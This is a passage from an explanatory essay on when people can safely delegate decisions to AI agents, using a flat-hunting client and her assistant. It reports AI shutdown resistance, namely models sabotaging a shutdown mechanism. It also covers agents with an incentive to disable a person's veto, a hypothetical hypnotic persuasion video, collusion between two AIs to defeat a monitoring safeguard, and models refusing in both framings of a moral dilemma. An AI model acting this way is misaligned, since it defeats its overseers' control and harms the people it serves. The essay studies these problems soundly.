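The theorem is so demanding partly because, under its definition of valuing an agent, a tiny loss in one far-fetched decision counts against the agent as much as a disaster does. The theorem therefore identifies agents that never do worse than one would by choosing for oneself, but not agents with low regret.

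### Three flats, one city, any decision

Suppose the client's true weights on commute, rent and space are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and her assistant uses 0.522, 0.304 and 0.174, the sum reciprocal weights for her ranking of the three. To let it choose among flats P, Q and R, she only has to believe that its weights lie in P's region, the set of weights that rank P first. Even an assistant that put all its weight on commute would choose P.

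If the client lets the assistant choose among all the flats in the city, they will sometimes disagree. Suppose two flats have the same rent, but one scores 0.38 higher on commute and the other scores higher on space by the full scale. The client narrowly prefers the larger flat, by 0.200 to 0.190, and the assistant prefers the closer one, by 0.198 to 0.174. She doesn't value the assistant in the strict sense, but she can never lose more than 0.052 because of its weights.

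She may gain much more than that from the assistant's search. If scores are random and independent and she has time to compare three flats, the best of them is worth about 0.65 to her. The best of the 200 that the assistant compares is worth about 0.91. Even after subtracting the largest possible loss, she gains more than 0.2.

If the assistant may decide anything at all, she can't tell from its weights on three attributes how it will handle her savings or her medical treatment. She would have to believe that she would agree with its preference between any two acts it could take, once she understood that preference.

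Most real delegation covers more than one decision but not all of them, so Herrmann and colleagues also compare expected results over the decisions likely to come up. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice gains 2 on average by opening it. Before deciding whether to open it, Bob can rule out one of the two values it doesn't contain, but he values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he shared her values, delegating to him would raise her average to 2.33. With his actual values, her average would be 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets by opening the box herself, so she should not delegate.

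Bob may also have access to options that Alice lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call his reach. In another example, each of them faces a random box from those within reach. Alice has three boxes and averages 0.67. Bob has the same three and two more that never result in a loss, so he averages 1.9 even though he and Alice have the same beliefs and values. She would gain from delegating even if he charged a fee of 1. But greater reach can do harm if the extra options include terrible ones.

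She can learn by trial and error whether to delegate small, frequent decisions, though Herrmann and colleagues note that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. She also has to judge the agent's abilities correctly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that current AI models tend to be overconfident, and that small misunderstandings can spread quickly when one agent passes work to another.

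### The case for bounded tasks

These results support the view that an agent with a bounded task needs only enough information to rank the options in that task. The order of the client's weights alone was enough to choose P, without first settling her views on population ethics. The same agent can be safe in one job and unsafe in another, so it makes sense to assess its safety for each job.

Carlsmith similarly thinks that safety only requires an AI's motivations to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. The motivations don't have to be human-like or correct in every conceivable case. He concedes that this leaves a standard worry, the "nearest unblocked strategy." An AI with some long-term goals and scruples about how to pursue them may look for the closest harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out.

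That worry matters little for an assistant that can only sign one of three leases, but it matters more for one that can design its own plans, because there will be many plans close to any it rejects.

### Agents that create their own options

A task can have a bounded goal but an unbounded set of options. Suppose the client asks a very capable agent to find her a home near work without giving it a list to choose from. It could persuade a tenant to move out, buy the building or get her employer to relocate. Her order of weights ranks the resulting flats but doesn't account for the effect on the tenant who moved out.

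Armstrong argues in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* that a full understanding of how to extend human values to new situations is necessary for alignment, and almost sufficient. His reason is that a powerful AI will reach situations that are "morally underdefined." People's answers to the same moral question may then depend on its phrasing, so the AI has no ready answer to look up.

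Requiring an AI to behave in ordinary ways with ordinary results doesn't help much. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that makes a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable. The video looks normal, but its color scheme happens to hypnotize that particular viewer. The AI found it by searching normal-looking videos for the most effective one. In general terms, a convincing video has convinced someone, which meets the requirement.

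An agent told to keep side effects small also needs to know a good deal about what people value, because otherwise it can't tell which effects count as small. Repainting every door in a city is a bigger physical change than removing one beam from an occupied house, but people care far more about the beam.

The agent might not need the full value function if it had a reliable rule for working it out. A page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, suggests that this rule could be much shorter than the values themselves. The page, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, adds that as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

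Armstrong's argument is strong for an agent that can act on the world without restriction. It is weaker as a claim about powerful AI in general, because people can also limit what an agent can do. A brilliant assistant that can only sign one of the listed leases can't evict anyone, but its client misses the flats that a freer agent would have found.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

Others hope to use a capable agent without either a full value function or a short list. The agent would act when its partial knowledge is enough to decide, and otherwise ask or do nothing. Armstrong describes Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, as holding that an AI should act only in ways that ordinary people would judge good, and do nothing if a plan seems too strange. In a comment Armstrong quotes, Byrnes suggests tests such as whether a plan has less than a 1 percent resemblance to causing destruction.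 Shah would have a well-motivated AI explain the options and their consequences, then ask.

This approach is attractive because recognizing an acceptable plan takes much less knowledge than ranking all plans. The assistant can reject Q, see that the client's order leaves open the choice between P and N, and ask her which she wants. If the assistant is too cautious, she usually loses only some time.

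But sometimes nobody can answer in time. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, doing nothing is an act whose value is that of the status quo. Suppose the client's present lease ends tonight, she isn't answering her phone, and she would hate to be without a home. The assistant still can't rank P and N, but each is better than no flat under every weighting that fits what she has said. If it does nothing whenever it can't rank two options, it will pick an option that both of them dominate. To avoid this, it has to know something about how bad doing nothing is.

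What counts as doing nothing also depends on what will happen by default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver tells him to. In the second, he will do so unless the driver stops him. If a model answers "no" when asked whether to tell him and "no" when asked whether to stop him, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies quickly in the second. The table gives results for four of the models.

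| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary decisions. The researchers chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate of double refusals was 30 percent on those dilemmas, but about 17 percent on a random sample of the original pool. The models in the table are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

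Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the double refusals, although some of its answers shifted to "yes" both times. Asking it to argue against its first answer increased the double refusals.

An agent that follows the rule "when in doubt, do nothing" would refuse both times by design. Whoever sets the default then decides what happens to the deer. One reply is that people shouldn't give such an agent any task where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car. That is sensible, but people would then have to choose the agent's tasks in advance, much as the case for bounded tasks requires.

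### Who words the question

If the client does answer her phone, the assistant still has to decide what to say. It could tell her that N would save her 2,400 pounds a year, or that N would add about 125 hours of travel a year, assuming 250 working days. Both are true, but each favors a different flat. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns managers that a system which proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority, even if a person formally signs off on every decision.

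In Armstrong's account, Shah answers that if the client's choice depends on the wording, the assistant should ask how she would like it to put such questions. Armstrong objects that the wording of this question matters too, and that an AI can word it well, and know when to ask, much more easily if it already knows people's preferences. An AI with bad motives would use its skill to get around the requirement to ask, so the method depends on the AI having good motives, which the method doesn't supply.

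Byrnes replies that there are two ways to build an AI that is helpful and respects norms. In the first, people grade its behavior on both qualities, and training pushes it toward high grades. He agrees that this would probably produce an AI that only appears helpful, unless researchers had better tools for seeing inside it. In the second, which he prefers, the AI learns the concept of being helpful and respecting norms, and uses its own understanding of its whole plan to check the plan against that concept. An AI that knew its video worked by hypnosis would then reject the video, even if no viewer could tell.

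This answers the hypnosis example if the AI has learned the concept well and its check controls what it does. Another commenter suggests a safeguard that relies less on the AI's motives. A second AI would present the best case against the plan to a different human judge, and a dramatic difference between the two judges' reactions would show that something had gone wrong. The commenter adds that the first AI might defeat this safeguard by hiding an offer to the second AI in the plan.

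### What makes an agent defer

An agent that asks also has to respect the answer. The standard model is the off-switch game, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, on which Benavoli and colleagues based their own. Suppose the assistant gives a 70 percent chance that signing for N would be worth 0.2 more to the client than waiting, and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth 0.3 less. If it signs, she gains 0.05 on average. If it asks and she always knows what is best for her, she gains 0.14, because she stops it in the bad case. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

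0.14 − 0.23e

Asking her is better than signing as long as she is wrong less than 39 percent of the time. If the assistant were 95 percent sure that N is better, asking would be better only if she were wrong less than about 7 percent of the time. An overconfident assistant will therefore stop asking too soon.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent has this incentive to preserve a person's veto only if its uncertainty is well calibrated, it trusts the person's judgment, and it can't get the same information another way. If an assistant could learn as much by reading its client's messages, it might prefer to disable her veto, read them and then decide.

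*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the incentive to defer can also fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. If the assistant has read the surveyor's report and the client hasn't, acting without her may lead to a better result by her standards, even if she is perfectly rational. If she knows everything relevant, deferring to her is never worse by those standards.

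One could instead build deference into the agent's values, but that deference must also be specified. Benavoli and colleagues show that a weighted sum is not enough. If the value of being shut down is independent of what the person says, a robot that cares enough to be useful will often try to get its shutdown button pressed or to prevent it from being pressed. The value of shutdown must therefore depend on the person's instruction, and obeying that instruction must take strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. This rule is short, but Benavoli and colleagues say it is hard to learn from preference data.

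*The Veto Variable* describes a different proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences. The agent would be neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time, so it could accept shutdown without being uncertain about its objective.

Writing an instruction down doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence over what a user says.

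People have less to specify if the agent asks them questions and defers to their answers. A fair way to word the questions and a rule that the answers take strict priority are much simpler than a ranking of every possible future. But they still take work, mostly to make sure that they govern what the agent does.

### Knowing values and being guided by them

Language models know a great deal about what people want, which might seem to make delegation easier. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then new, should change how hard people think alignment is. He pointed to a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI that compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, so Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to make that kind of mistake.

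Barnett summarizes the reply from MIRI's researchers as saying that they never doubted an AI could understand human values, and that they thought the hard part was getting it to care about them. He accepts this but says they also described a problem between understanding and caring, which they called value identification. Solving it requires a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave sensible answers when people asked, so Barnett considers it well on the way to a function about as good as an average person's judgment. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

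Lee and colleagues' results are some evidence against treating a model's answers as such a function. A function of outcomes should assign the same value to the deer's death whether or not the friend is waiting for permission. But people are inconsistent in the same way, so this alone doesn't put the models below Barnett's human standard. However, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues that found a stronger preference for inaction in language models than in people.

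Such a function would also have to remain accurate when a system searches for the options it rates highest. In the best-of-N experiments, reward models that judged ordinary answers well went wrong when the system used them to pick from very long lists. Judgment as good as an average person's may be enough to check one lease, but not to choose the highest-rated of a billion plans. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgment. That is fair for a system that advises people, but less so for one that searches hard for plans that score well by its own judgment.

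Broad knowledge helps most with attributes that nobody listed. A model trained on thousands of tenants' complaints can add dryness to the list without being told that damp matters, then ask the client about it. This greatly weakens the objection that an agent must already know a person's values to tell when to ask.

Knowing the client's values doesn't make the agent want to ask her. In the model of Herrmann and colleagues, an agent's knowledge of the client's values is part of its beliefs, while its own utility function drives its choices, and the theorem sets conditions on both. A letting agent, for example, knows that tenants dislike damp. He will use that knowledge to steer a client away from flat M if he wants to find her a good home, but if he earns a bonus for letting M, he will use it to choose which page of the surveyor's report to leave out.
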